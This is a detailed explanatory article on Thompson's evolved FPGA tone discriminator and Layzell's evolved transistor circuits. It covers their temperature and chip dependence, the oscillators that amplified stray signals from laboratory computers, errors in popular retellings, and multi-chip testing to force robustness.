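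They could not explain why A started in one way or the other. Its initial state depended on the length of the pulse, so some physical quantity must have been changing slowly while the logic was static. They guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance was charging or discharging during the pulse, but they could not be sure.

A rough calculation shows what this guess would require. When a capacitance C charges through a resistance R, the time it takes is of the order of R × C. To distinguish 50 microseconds from 500, that time should be somewhere around 100 microseconds. If the stray capacitance were 0.1 picofarads, a value chosen only for illustration, the resistance would have to be

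R = (100 × 10⁻⁶ s) / (0.1 × 10⁻¹² F) = 10⁹ ohms

This resistance is a billion ohms. A switched-on transistor has a resistance of perhaps a few thousand ohms and would charge the same capacitance in less than a nanosecond. The slow charging would therefore need something like the tiny leakage current of a switched-off transistor. Designers of digital circuits can usually ignore such currents when they work out timing.

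The effect would also have to reset quickly. A gap of 200 nanoseconds was enough to separate two pulses, so most of what built up during the first must have disappeared before the second began. This could happen if the charge leaked slowly while part A was static and returned rapidly to its starting point when part A oscillated. The charge would need to change the voltage only slightly, because the loops in part A amplified a small initial difference into two distinct oscillations.

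No later work appears to have identified the effect, so Thompson and Layzell's account remains incomplete at this step, although it explains what happens before and after it.

### How the grey cells adjusted the delays

The analysis also explained what the grey cells were doing. Parts B and C give the right answer only if signals from part A reach them at the right moments, so the delays along those connections are crucial. Every grey cell was on or next to the path of one of these signals. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the effect was similar to interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

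A cell can alter the delay of a nearby signal without being connected to that signal's path. Two wires that run side by side act as a small capacitor. If the voltage on one changes while a signal is travelling along the other, the wire carrying the signal needs slightly more or less charge to reach its new level, so the signal arrives slightly later or earlier. Clamping the neighbouring cell would remove this influence. A disturbance in the shared power supply could also change the delay, since gates slow down when their supply voltage drops. Thompson and Layzell did not establish which mechanism was responsible, but either would fit their finding that the grey cells adjusted sensitive delays.

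The grey cells were therefore separate from the unknown effect that measured the pulse. The pulse length had already determined which oscillation part A would produce, and the grey cells helped parts B and C interpret that oscillation correctly. This fits the mild damage from clamping most of the grey cells, since a small error in a delay would make the circuit less reliable but still able to tell long pulses from short ones.

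The final circuit was also more digital than Thompson had expected. In 1997, according to Davidson, he thought its feedback loops were unlikely to sustain the logic levels 0 and 1. But parts A and B held fixed logic levels for almost the whole of every pulse. Only the slow change during the pulse and the oscillations after it could not be described by logic.

An unclocked circuit with feedback can run correctly for a long time and then suddenly start behaving differently. The five-second tests used during evolution would not have revealed such a fault. But each high half-cycle of the input forced the tone discriminator's logic back to the same state, so unwanted patterns could not build up over many cycles. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term failures of this kind were highly unlikely. The reset did not protect against changes in the silicon itself, such as those caused by temperature.

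### Errors in popular accounts

Many later descriptions of the experiment, including Damn Interesting's widely copied web article *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), say that the circuit used 37 cells. The number probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route by which they could influence the output. But Thompson's total of 32 already included the grey cells. If there were five grey cells, as Davidson reported, only 27 of the 32 had a signal path to the output.

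Damn Interesting also states that disabling any one of the five disconnected cells stopped the circuit from telling the tones apart. That exaggerates what Thompson saw. Only the bottom-right cell had a severe effect when he clamped it, and that cell was not fully disconnected, because two working signals passed through it.

A more scholarly version appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In it, Thompson disables everything outside "the main powered circuit", assuming this will make no difference, and then finds that performance has dropped. In fact, all the cells had power, and his program tested the clamps one by one, keeping only those that seemed harmless. The collection also presents electromagnetic coupling as fact, although Thompson had offered it as one of two possibilities.

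Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts, goes further and says that the circuit relied on "magnetic flux and quantum weirdness". A reader replied that Thompson's paper discusses coupling through electromagnetic fields or power lines and does not mention quantum mechanics. Nothing in the 1999 analysis points to a quantum effect beyond those that make the transistors in every conventional chip work.

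Claims about the circuit's efficiency have also grown. Davidson wrote that it had fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. Thompson thought it reasonable to say that the circuit took up significantly less silicon than a human design would, but added that such claims "are always open to attack from genius designers".

By 1999, Thompson and Layzell could explain how the circuit reset itself, how it turned two oscillations into a steady output, and why the grey cells mattered. They had not found the physical quantity that changed while the input was high. Thompson's remark to Davidson was accurate in 1997, but the most persistent error about the circuit is the claim that nobody understands how it works, which Damn Interesting reported eight years after the analysis appeared.

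## How far the circuit depended on temperature, position and chip

Some physical property of the silicon timed the pulses, so anything that altered the silicon could also alter the timing. After the run, Thompson warmed and cooled the chip to see how the circuit responded. He also loaded the evolved configurations into a different part of the chip.

### The margin around the two tones

For the temperature tests, he applied square waves between 0.625 and 31.25 kilohertz and averaged the output voltage over five seconds at each frequency. He took the first readings with the chip's case at 31.2 °C. During evolution, the case had stayed within about 5 degrees of this temperature. In these readings, the output was steady above about 4.5 kilohertz and below about 1.6 kilohertz, the limits described earlier.

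The two test tones had periods of 0.096 and 0.960 milliseconds. The faster tone's period could have been 2.3 times as long, or 0.22 milliseconds (4.5 kilohertz), before the output became unsteady. The slower tone's period could shrink by only about a third, to 0.63 milliseconds (1.6 kilohertz).

The fitness function did not directly reward this margin. As long as nothing drifted, a circuit with limits just inside the two test periods would have scored as well as one with limits far from both.

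### A light bulb and an open window

Thompson heated the chip's case to 43.0 °C by placing a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. Each change shifted the circuit's response curve sideways, far enough that the output became unsteady for one of the test tones.

| Case temperature | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
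|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | Mostly 0 V, with brief pulses to 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 31.2 °C | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |
| 43.0 °C | Steady 0 V | Mostly 5 V, with brief pulses to 0 V |

The circuit still gave the right output most of the time at both extremes. If the output at 43.0 °C had dropped to 0 volts for 2 per cent of the faster tone, for example, the average would have been 4.9 volts and the fitness about 2 per cent lower. But a device that reacted to every change in the output would have received false signals.

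A conventional design could avoid this drift by timing the tones against a quartz crystal, whose frequency barely changes with temperature. With one tick per microsecond, a cycle of the faster tone would last 96 ticks on a hot day or a cold one. The evolved circuit had no outside reference. Its output depended on how much something inside its components changed during a pulse, and Thompson pointed out that resistance, capacitance and gate delay all vary with temperature. If heat speeds up the internal change, a pulse that used to count as short can count as long.

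The curve moved in that direction. When the chip was hot, the short pulses of the 10 kHz tone sometimes sent the output low, as only long pulses had done before. When it was cold, the long pulses of the 1 kHz tone sometimes sent the output high. The circuit's internal timing therefore ran faster in a hot chip and slower in a cold one.

Logic gates usually respond to heat in the opposite way. Davidson noted that computer hobbyists can raise a microprocessor's clock speed if they keep it cool, because its transistors settle faster in the cold. If the circuit had measured pulses by adding up gate delays, heat should have moved the curve the other way.

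The size of the shift is another clue, because gate delays typically change by only a fraction of a per cent per degree. Warming the chip by 11.8 degrees moved one limit from 0.22 milliseconds to below 0.096, a factor of more than 2.3. Cooling it by 7.7 degrees moved the other from 0.63 milliseconds to above 0.96, a factor of more than 1.5. These factors work out at roughly 6 or 7 per cent per degree.

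Leakage currents in silicon change much faster with temperature. A common rule of thumb is that they double about every 10 degrees, which means they rise by about 7 per cent per degree. The temperature readings therefore fit the idea that a tiny leakage current was charging or discharging a stray capacitance during each pulse. This evidence is circumstantial, because it comes from only three temperatures and other properties of silicon can also change quickly with heat.

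### Gradual drift and sudden failure

Thompson reported that the circuit worked perfectly from roughly 26 to 36 °C, the range of about 10 degrees that the population had experienced during evolution. He thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". He did not locate the exact limits, but the lower one must lie between 23.5 °C and about 26 °C, and the upper one between about 36 °C and 43.0 °C. Davidson treated the range Thompson had confirmed as the most the circuit could tolerate when he wrote that it "only works over a 10 °C range".

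Even so, the range was narrow by the standards of digital electronics. Davidson gave −20 to 80 °C as typical for a microprocessor. The gates in a microprocessor also slow down as it warms, but this doesn't affect the results as long as signals arrive before the next clock tick. If the slowest path between two registers takes 8 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 10, heat can slow the path to 9 nanoseconds without changing any bits. If the path takes longer than 10, the register copies its input before the new value has arrived and may store the wrong bit. A digital circuit therefore tends to behave identically up to its thermal limit and then fail abruptly.

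A change of temperature shifted the evolved circuit's response curve immediately, even while both test tones were still outside the unsteady zone. Errors began as brief pulses and grew more frequent as the curve moved further. An engineer monitoring the output could notice the problem early, but would have a much narrower temperature range to work with. Davidson called this narrow range a serious drawback, because a circuit that needs a temperature controller is no longer a cheap, low-power device.

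### Moving the circuit across the chip

Delays and capacitances vary slightly between chips and between parts of the same chip. To find out how much this mattered, Thompson loaded each of the 50 strings from generation 5,000 in turn into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same FPGA. The cells kept the same functions and connections, but the circuit occupied different silicon.

The string that was best in the original corner lost about 7 per cent of its fitness. A perfect circuit's average outputs for the two tones differ by 5 volts, so a 7 per cent loss would reduce the difference to about 4.65 volts. The circuit still behaved almost correctly, but Davidson reasonably called it unreliable because it no longer gave a steady output for both tones.

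Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness in the new region. The 50 strings were close relatives, and some of the differences between them probably had little or no effect in the original corner. Those differences could matter in the new region because they changed which wires and transistors a signal passed through or beside. A population with several versions of the same circuit was therefore more likely to contain one that suited the new silicon.

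Thompson then let evolution continue in the new region, and the population recovered perfect performance within 100 generations. A hundred generations take about seven hours at five seconds per test, whereas the original run took about 12 days to reach generation 4,100. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, its best string again lost fitness, but another member still worked perfectly, as before.

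The loss was much smaller than in the Sussex group's 1995 simulation, where new gate delays left the circuit no better than a random one. But those delays could change by up to a factor of five, far more than one would expect between two regions of a chip. The 1996 result also came from one move and one return, so it shows little about how much the loss would vary from region to region.

### A second chip

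Moving the circuit to another chip is a harder test, because two chips can come from different batches and differ in ways that affect every cell. Thompson raised the question of whether the circuit would work on another chip in 1996 but did not report a test. By 1999, he and Layzell had reported that it performed worse on a second, nominally identical XC6216. They did not give a figure for the loss or say whether another member of the population did better.

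More recent measurements indicate how much chips of the same model can differ. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed ring oscillator onto four Lattice FPGAs. They let each chip reach its normal operating temperature in a room at 20 °C, then measured the oscillator's frequency. The slowest ran at 9.365 megahertz and the fastest at 9.912, a difference of about 6 per cent.

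These chips are a different make from Thompson's, but a 6 per cent difference in timing would not explain his result. If all the timings on the second XC6216 had shifted by that much in either direction, both test tones would still have been well outside the unsteady zone.

The loss on the second chip therefore probably had a more specific cause. Parts B and C needed signals from part A to arrive at the right moments, so a small change in one delay could matter more than the same change in all of them. The unidentified effect that timed the pulses may also vary between chips much more than gate speed does. Other evolved circuits may not transfer as well as Thompson's did in 1996. An oscillator evolved by Whitley and colleagues was far more fragile when moved between chips.

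### How the results became "one chip, one temperature"

The tone discriminator worked perfectly over a range of about 10 degrees and made only occasional errors just beyond it. Its performance fell on the second chip, but it did not fail completely. Many people have heard instead that the circuit worked only at one temperature and only on the chip where it evolved. Taubes gave an early version of this story, writing that all of Thompson's evolved circuits stopped working if the temperature changed by a few degrees or if Thompson loaded them onto an apparently identical chip.

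Damn Interesting was more careful, reporting that the final program "did not work reliably" on other FPGAs of the same type, which is a fair description of degraded performance. But a reader commenting on the article took it to mean that the design "only works on one specimen of the chip", and suggested evolving circuits on many chips at varying temperatures and voltages. Thompson had proposed something close to this in 1996.

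In *The Descent Of The Man-Made*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, Andrew Maddox writes that the program "wasn't effective" on "another chip of 100 FPGAs". But the XC6216 is a single FPGA, and the search could use 100 of its cells.

These accounts also leave out the rest of the population, although Davidson did mention that another member of the final generation worked in the new region of the chip. The best string depended on its original position, but this closely related string worked almost perfectly in the new one.

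### Why selection allowed the dependence

During the original run, every score came from the same corner of the same chip. A string that used behaviour common to all XC6216 cells would have had the same chance of being selected as an equally high-scoring string that used an unusually slow connection in that corner. If the slow connection gave even a slight advantage, the string that used it would leave more offspring. The disadvantage of relying on that connection would appear only on silicon without it, where the search never tested any strings.

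The temperature varied slowly. Each generation took about four minutes, so all 50 candidates were tested at nearly the same temperature, but almost 350 generations passed in a day. A circuit that worked only in the warmth of the afternoon would have ranked lower at night, so selection could favour circuits that tolerated the laboratory's normal temperature range.

It may also explain the wide margin around the two tones, since a circuit with limits close to either tone would have failed first as the temperature drifted. But Thompson did not run a comparison at constant temperature, so it is unclear how much of the tolerance came from selection.

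By the same reasoning, he proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's quirks would then score lower.

According to Taubes, Thompson described the problem as overexploiting the physics of the chips. The equipment around the chip also stayed constant during evolution, and Taubes reported that some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the activity of the PC that ran the genetic algorithm. When Thompson slightly changed the PC's program during a public demonstration, the circuit stopped working.

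## Oscillators that turned out to be radio receivers

Thompson could not attach instruments to the inside of an FPGA, so he had little chance of finding out how a circuit came to depend on the PC beside it. His colleague Paul Layzell built a circuit board with connections that a probe could reach, and used it to evolve circuits from individual transistors. Several of these circuits also came to rely on things elsewhere in the laboratory, but Layzell could trace some of these dependencies because he could probe the circuits.

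### The evolvable motherboard

FPGAs had other drawbacks for research, since nearly all were made of digital parts and their wiring suited the modular way engineers design. Layzell (1998) argued in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that nobody yet knew which components or wiring would suit evolution best, so a research tool should let the experimenter change both.

His evolvable motherboard takes up to six plug-in boards, which carry whatever components the experimenter chooses. Each connects to eight wires, and programmable switches can join the wires in any combination. The switches form a triangle instead of a square, since joining wire 3 to wire 7 is the same as joining wire 7 to wire 3. The board's 1,500 or so switches allow roughly 10^420 different circuits.

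Most of those circuits are useless. In a random string about half the switches are closed, which almost certainly joins every wire to every other and shorts out the components. Some settings could also have destroyed the board, because a switch burns out at about 25 milliamps. Layzell therefore arranged the power supply so that any short circuit had to pass through at least two switches. Each has a resistance of at least 50 ohms, so a 2.5-volt supply could drive at most 25 milliamps through them (2.5 volts / 100 ohms).

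The resistance that protected the board also meant that every switch acted as a circuit component. Each switch was a semiconductor device on a chip with 127 others. When closed, it behaved like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, and when open, it was a very large resistance rather than a complete break. Layzell expected that evolved circuits might use these properties. To test this, he planned to rebuild the same circuit using different switches, or on an ordinary board with resistors in place of the switches.

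### Inverters that used the switches and the oscilloscope

His first experiments, the first to evolve circuits from transistors on real hardware, aimed only to produce an inverter. In one run he placed a hand-designed inverter in an otherwise random population. It used a single transistor, and its high and low outputs were too close together to be useful. Over about 470 generations the best score rose from 32,000 to 97,000, out of a possible 140,000.

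The improved circuit still had one transistor, with power, input and output connected to it at the same points. The main difference was that more switches were closed between the transistor and the 0-volt line. Connecting switches in parallel lowers their combined resistance, so two 50-ohm switches act as one 25-ohm resistor. The search had used every spare path for this connection, and the lower resistance let the transistor pull the output voltage lower.

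Another run started from an entirely random population. It produced nothing useful for about 2,000 generations, then reached a near-perfect inverter within about 50 more. The result puzzled Layzell because the circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line. Current needs a complete path from one side of the supply to the other, so the circuit should not have worked.

The missing path ran through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. An oscilloscope draws very little current, but its input connects to ground, here through a resistance of 10 million ohms. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the inverter stopped working. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that a simulation of the circuit worked when it included a resistor to represent the oscilloscope.

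This inverter did not need particular transistors. Layzell swapped the plug-in board for others with the same types of transistor, and the scores hardly changed. A circuit can therefore tolerate new components and still depend on test equipment that was present during every evaluation.

A third inverter used eight of its ten available transistors, and removing any one of the eight made it fail. Layzell then removed transistors one at a time and tested all 50 members of the population. But whichever one he removed, at least one member still scored more than 75 per cent of the maximum. Thompson had seen something similar when he moved his final population across the chip. Layzell suggested that evolved circuits might be portable if a manufacturer implemented a whole population instead of a single design.

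### Why a random circuit rarely oscillates

For the next task, Layzell chose an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal with no input. The target frequency was 25 kilohertz, one cycle every 40 microseconds. Engineers normally set such a rhythm with a resistor and a capacitor. With a 10,000-ohm resistor, a charging time of 40 microseconds calls for

C = (40 × 10⁻⁶ s) / (10⁴ Ω) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ F

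or 4 nanofarads. A capacitor of that size takes up too much room on a chip, so manufacturers usually add it outside, at some expense. Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors and no capacitors. Thompson's tone discriminator had kept time without any, which suggested that stray capacitance might be enough here too.

In a bipolar transistor, a small current into one terminal controls a larger current between the other two. The transistor amplifies only if the surrounding circuit keeps its voltages and currents within a suitable range, known as the operating point. A ring of three logic gates starts to oscillate as soon as it has power, because the manufacturer has arranged the transistors in each gate to amplify. Ten transistors joined at random will hardly ever have the right operating points.

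Amplification is also only part of what an oscillator needs. A signal that travels once round the feedback loop has to come back in step with itself and at the same strength. If it comes back weaker, the oscillation dies away. Aggarwal (2003), in *Evolving Sinusoidal Oscillators Using Genetic Algorithms*, expressed these conditions through an equation that describes the whole circuit:

as² + bs + c = 0

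The coefficients a, b and c depend on the resistors and capacitors. The circuit produces a steady sine wave only if b, which represents damping, is exactly zero. The frequency is then √(c/a) / 2π.

Aggarwal searched for circuits built around an operational amplifier, a ready-made amplifier with very high gain, and scored them by analysing their equations. He pointed out that if only oscillators earned credit, the fitness landscape would be flat apart from isolated spikes, and selection could not guide the search towards them. He therefore gave partial credit to circuits that met some of the conditions for oscillation. Some circuits then kept a high partial score for many generations without ever becoming oscillators, so he penalised circuits whose scores stayed the same for too long.

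Layzell ran into the same flat landscape on real hardware. His preliminary runs rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, and they confirmed that the right conditions were extremely unlikely to arise by chance. He then rewarded the amplitude of any output, even if it was only noise, because a circuit that amplifies noise has at least one transistor at a working operating point, and an amplifier can become an oscillator if enough of its output returns to its input in phase. But the new rule also rewarded a circuit for amplifying anything else that reached its input.

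### A score based on two milliseconds

The frequency had to be measured carefully to avoid aliasing, an error in which a fast signal passes for a slower one. If a computer had read the output voltage directly every 100 microseconds, for example, a 20-kilohertz wave would have completed exactly two cycles between readings. Each reading would have caught the wave at the same point, so the computer would have recorded a constant voltage. Aliasing did affect the search described in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), which reports FPGA oscillators that satisfied the fitness test by aliasing a harmonic, a whole-number multiple of the target frequency.

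Layzell avoided this by placing a frequency-to-voltage converter between the motherboard and the PC. For any signal with an amplitude above 10 millivolts, the converter gave a steady voltage proportional to the frequency. The PC took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, and calculated the score:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

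Here a is the average amplitude and f is the average frequency. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so the ratio f_min/f_max is 1 for a steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. The vertical bars must mean absolute value, because otherwise the two target frequencies would cancel and the score would keep rising with f.

The constant k is the converter's output in volts per hertz. Layzell set the converter to give 3 volts at 25 kilohertz, so k is 3 / 25,000, or 0.00012. A steady signal at the 25-kilohertz target scores 3 points for frequency, and one at half that frequency scores 1.5. The score falls back to zero at 50 kilohertz, where the converter reaches its 6-volt limit.

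The 60-hertz threshold excluded mains hum, the faint 50-hertz signal that British power wiring induces in nearby electronics. Hum is very steady, so it would have scored well on the ratio, and without the threshold it would also have earned about 0.006 points for frequency. Even that small amount could have affected selection, which was by rank. Layzell had foreseen one way a circuit might earn credit for a signal from its surroundings, but the threshold did not exclude outside signals at higher frequencies.

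The following examples use invented outputs and assume that the amplitude is in volts.

| Output during the test | Average amplitude | Average frequency | Lowest / highest frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant voltage | 0 V | None | None | 0 |
| Amplified noise | 0.03 V | 25 kHz | 10 / 40 kHz | 0.78 |
| Amplified outside signal | 0.03 V | 24.5 kHz | 24.4 / 24.6 kHz | 2.95 |
| True oscillator | 0.10 V | 25 kHz | 25 / 25 kHz | 3.10 |

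In the third row, the bracket is 25,000 − 500 = 24,500, which becomes 2.94 when multiplied by k. The steadiness ratio of 0.992 reduces this to 2.92, and the amplitude adds 0.03. The circuit generates no oscillation itself, but it scores 95 per cent as much as the true oscillator and nearly four times as much as the noise amplifier. In a population of noise amplifiers, a mutation that let in a suitable outside signal would therefore raise the score considerably.

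The score covers only the two milliseconds of readings, about 50 cycles at the target frequency. If the outside signal drifted to 15 kilohertz a second later, the circuit would keep its 2.95 points. If a longer test recorded frequencies from 15 to 30 kilohertz, the ratio would be 0.5 and the circuit would lose at least half its frequency points.

Each test took less than eight milliseconds. The PC set the switches in under a millisecond, waited five milliseconds for the instruments to settle and spent two on the readings. A test of the tone discriminator took over 600 times as long. The short tests let the search get through several thousand generations quickly, but they could not distinguish a steady signal from one that happened to be steady during the test.

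### The circuits that did oscillate

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs of the search produced real oscillators, within 1 per cent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target. The FPGA oscillators of 1999 do not contradict this if their apparent match to the target came from aliasing.

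How the ten oscillators kept time remains unclear. On an oscilloscope, a typical one showed no sign of the beating found in the Sussex group's simulated network of 1995. A simulation that included all the parasitic capacitance Layzell expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly played an important role, but they were the only part of the motherboard he could not fully inspect. He could probe the two ends of a switch but not the circuitry inside its chip.

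The oscillators were also sensitive to their transistors. When Layzell replaced these with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. The BC109, which he had used in his inverters, typically multiplies a current by about 350, but Layzell notes that the gain of individual specimens ranges from 200 to 800. Engineers get round this variation with amplifiers that only need the gain to exceed a minimum, but these need about four times as many external components. Layzell's search tested every candidate on the same set of parts, as Thompson's had on a single chip.

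The evolved inverter had survived the same kind of swap, probably because its task was less demanding. An inverter works as long as its output ends up close enough to one limit or the other. But an oscillator's frequency depends on how fast each voltage changes, which any difference in gain or capacitance can alter.

### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then they stopped oscillating. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but a tiny disturbance apparently still reached the circuit's supply voltage.

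When Layzell loaded the same configuration again, the circuit oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off. Only the moment of disconnection had disrupted it, so these circuits did not need the iron as the inverter had needed the oscilloscope.

A circuit can behave like this if it has two stable states, one oscillating and one at rest. A pendulum clock is roughly similar, in that it keeps going once someone starts the pendulum but stays stopped if someone halts it. A sudden change in the supply could have stopped the circuit oscillating, and reloading the configuration would then have restarted it.

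However, the circuit failed to oscillate if the PC set the switches in a different order from the original, even though the final arrangement was identical. Bird and Layzell thought the circuit depended on an initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only one sequence could produce. While the PC is setting the switches, the board briefly becomes a series of other circuits. Each may leave charge on wires that later switches isolate, so two sequences can lead to the same wiring with different charges.

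The string that described the circuit did not include this sequence, because the PC's software had always used the same one. Every candidate started with that sequence, so the search never had to find a circuit that could start without it. The tone discriminator avoided the problem because each input pulse reset its logic. An oscillator has no input to reset it, and Layzell's test did not include stopping a running oscillator to see whether it would start again.

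### Signals from nearby computers

Other circuits scored highly without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs had rapidly fluctuating frequencies and amplitudes of only 10 to 50 millivolts, mostly not far above the 10 millivolts at which the converter began to register a signal. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory. These signals happened to be stable enough over two milliseconds for the circuits to score well.

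To pick up such signals, a circuit needed an aerial and an input that drew almost no current. The motherboard's printed tracks, the copper strips that serve as its wires, acted as the aerial. The tracks involved led to an open programmable switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. This left them almost isolated from the rest of the circuit, so even a very weak electric field could change their voltage.

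A rough calculation shows why the resistance matters. Suppose that a computer and the track act as the two plates of a capacitor of 0.01 picofarads, a value chosen only for illustration. At 25 kilohertz this has an impedance, or resistance to alternating current, of

1 / (2π × 25,000 × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 640 million ohms

About one part in 60,000 of the computer's signal would reach a circuit with an input of 10,000 ohms, compared with about one part in six for an input of 100 million ohms. The track's capacitance to ground would remove much of this advantage, but a usable signal could remain, since the circuit only had to amplify it to a few tens of millivolts.

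The word "radio" also needs some qualification. The wavelength at 25 kilohertz is 12 kilometres, so a circuit board a few metres from a computer would pick up the computer's electric field directly, much as one wire picks up interference from another. A radio set also selects one frequency from many and usually extracts a signal from a carrier wave. Bird and Layzell describe an aerial and an amplifier but report no evidence that the circuit did either of these things. They were mainly interested in the circuit as a new kind of sensor that nobody had designed.

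### The evidence for the radio account

The best direct evidence for the sensitive input was that a non-oscillating circuit's steady output voltage rose when a person brought a hand close to it. The voltage stayed high as long as the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. Bird and Layzell saw this in many of the circuits and compared the behaviour to that of an electrometer, an instrument that measures electric charge while drawing almost no current.

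The sustained rise suggests that the input was more isolated than the quoted minimum implies. If a track has a capacitance of 10 picofarads to its surroundings, a resistance of 100 million ohms would drain its charge in about a millisecond. Either the resistance was far higher, or the person's body kept supplying an alternating signal, such as mains hum, which the transistors turned into a steady voltage. Earthing the person would have removed the effect in both cases. The test supports the claim that the circuits responded to electric fields, but it does not identify the computers as the source of the signal that produced the circuits' scores.

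Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, a news report for *New Scientist*, says that Layzell and Bird identified a long track as the aerial after "exhaustive testing". Neither his report nor their paper describes the tests. The paper also gives no measured frequency for the signals in the air, no comparison between those signals and a circuit's output, and no count of how many of the 20 runs produced receivers. Ten runs failed to yield a successful oscillator, but some of those may have failed in other ways.

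Bird and Layzell wrote only that "it seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. Their explanation fits the weak, unsteady outputs and the high scores, and the fitness function would have favoured such circuits. But a signal from a computer might have reached the circuits through the cable between the motherboard and the PC that ran the search, or through the power supply, as well as through the air. The soldering iron's effect had already shown that disturbances could reach a circuit through its power supply.

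Popular versions dropped the qualification and reduced the several circuits to one. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) described a circuit that had "hacked the system by becoming a radio". Graham-Rowe wrote that the reason the winning circuit was a radio "still mystifies" the researchers. But their paper had already given much of the explanation, which was that the score rewarded amplification, even of noise. They could not say which change to the circuit had first let the signal in. Bird told Graham-Rowe that there was probably "one sudden key mutation".

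Bird and Layzell do not report two experiments that could have settled most of the remaining doubt. The first was to switch off the nearby PCs one at a time while watching the output, which would have shown whether one of them was the source. The second was to run the board from batteries inside an earthed metal box, with its cable to the PC disconnected once the switches were set, which would have distinguished signals in the air from signals on a wire.

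## Testing on several chips at once to force robustness

Layzell's receivers depended on the signals in his laboratory, and Thompson's tone discriminator depended on a narrow range of temperatures and on silicon much like the corner of the chip where it had evolved. Selection could not remove these dependencies, because the conditions were present in every test. Thompson's remedy was to vary the conditions so that a circuit relying on any one of them would lose fitness.

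### Ten chips in ten conditions

Thompson proposed testing on several chips in 1996, alongside his first results. The computer would load each candidate onto about ten FPGAs from different production batches, running at different temperatures and supply voltages. A candidate would score highly only if it performed well on all of them.

Each kind of variation exposes a different weakness. A string that relies on an unusually slow connection in one chip gets no benefit from it on the other nine. Heating a chip changes its leakage currents, which may have timed the pulses in the tone discriminator. Lowering the supply voltage slows every gate, which disrupts a circuit that needs two signals to arrive at particular times.

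Running all ten chips at the same time would add little to the length of the search. Testing them one after another would have stretched the original 5,000 generations from two weeks to nearly five months.

Selection can favour robust circuits only if the search can find some, and the 1996 circuit's timing mechanism left little room for improvement. The two tones' pulses differ in length by a factor of ten, and the output was unsteady across a zone between them that spans a factor of about 2.8. The circuit's internal timing could therefore drift by a factor of about 3.5 before one of the tones fell into that zone. Thompson's three temperature readings suggest a drift of 6 or 7 per cent per degree, which would reach that limit in about 20 degrees. Even with the unsteady zone perfectly centred, such a circuit would fall far short of the 100-degree range that Davidson gave for a typical microprocessor.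 To cover that range, it would need to keep time in another way, using either a source that does not drift or two effects whose drifts cancel.

Circuits from other laboratories had the same weakness. *Evolving oscillators in silico*, from Bell Labs, reports that the frequencies of its FPGA oscillators were sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon they ran on.

### The operational envelope

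Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, based the proposal on an operational envelope, the range of conditions in which a circuit has to work. A manufacturer's data sheet similarly specifies the ranges of temperature and supply voltage in which a chip will work. An evolved circuit's envelope also has to cover the chips it may be loaded onto, and can include its position on the chip and the equipment around it.

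Thompson built a rig to test circuits on several FPGAs kept in different conditions. *Designer chips* (Rudall, 1998), a news item from the same year, reported that researchers at Sussex were changing the fitness test in new experiments to produce circuits that could tolerate temperature changes and faults.

An envelope contains endless combinations of conditions, but a rig can test only a few. If an engineer specifies a highest and a lowest temperature, a highest and a lowest voltage, and two manufacturers, there are eight combinations. Allowing two positions on the chip makes sixteen. A rig with fewer than sixteen chips must leave some combinations out, unless it changes the conditions during the run.

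Testing at the extremes makes sense if a condition's effect changes steadily across the range. Heat moved the tone discriminator's response curve one way and cold moved it the other, so a similar circuit that works at both ends of a temperature range will very probably work in the middle. This is less certain for a circuit that depends on a resonance or on two signals arriving at the same time, which could pass at 0 °C and 60 °C and still fail at 30 °C.

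### Four chips and an optional clock

In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell tried the method on the original task of telling a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. Silva and Floriano describe the experiment in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (2009), a student report from the University of São Paulo.

The rig tested each candidate on four XC6216s, so a single configuration had to work on all of them. The chips came from different manufacturers, ran at different temperatures, and had different power supplies and programming interfaces. The search again controlled a 10 by 10 block of cells, but the block was in a different place on each chip.

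Evolution could change ten multiplexers in each cell. Nine of them account for the 18 bits per cell in the 1996 experiment. The tenth, a new one, determined whether the cell passed on its result immediately or through its flip-flop, which updated only on a clock tick.

A single 6-megahertz crystal outside the chips supplied the clock signal. The clock made the task far easier, because a high pulse lasts 3,000 ticks in the slower tone and 300 in the faster one, and temperature hardly affects the crystal's frequency. But a cell did not have to use the clock. As in the 1995 robot controller, evolution could mix clocked and free-running parts instead of producing a fully synchronous design.

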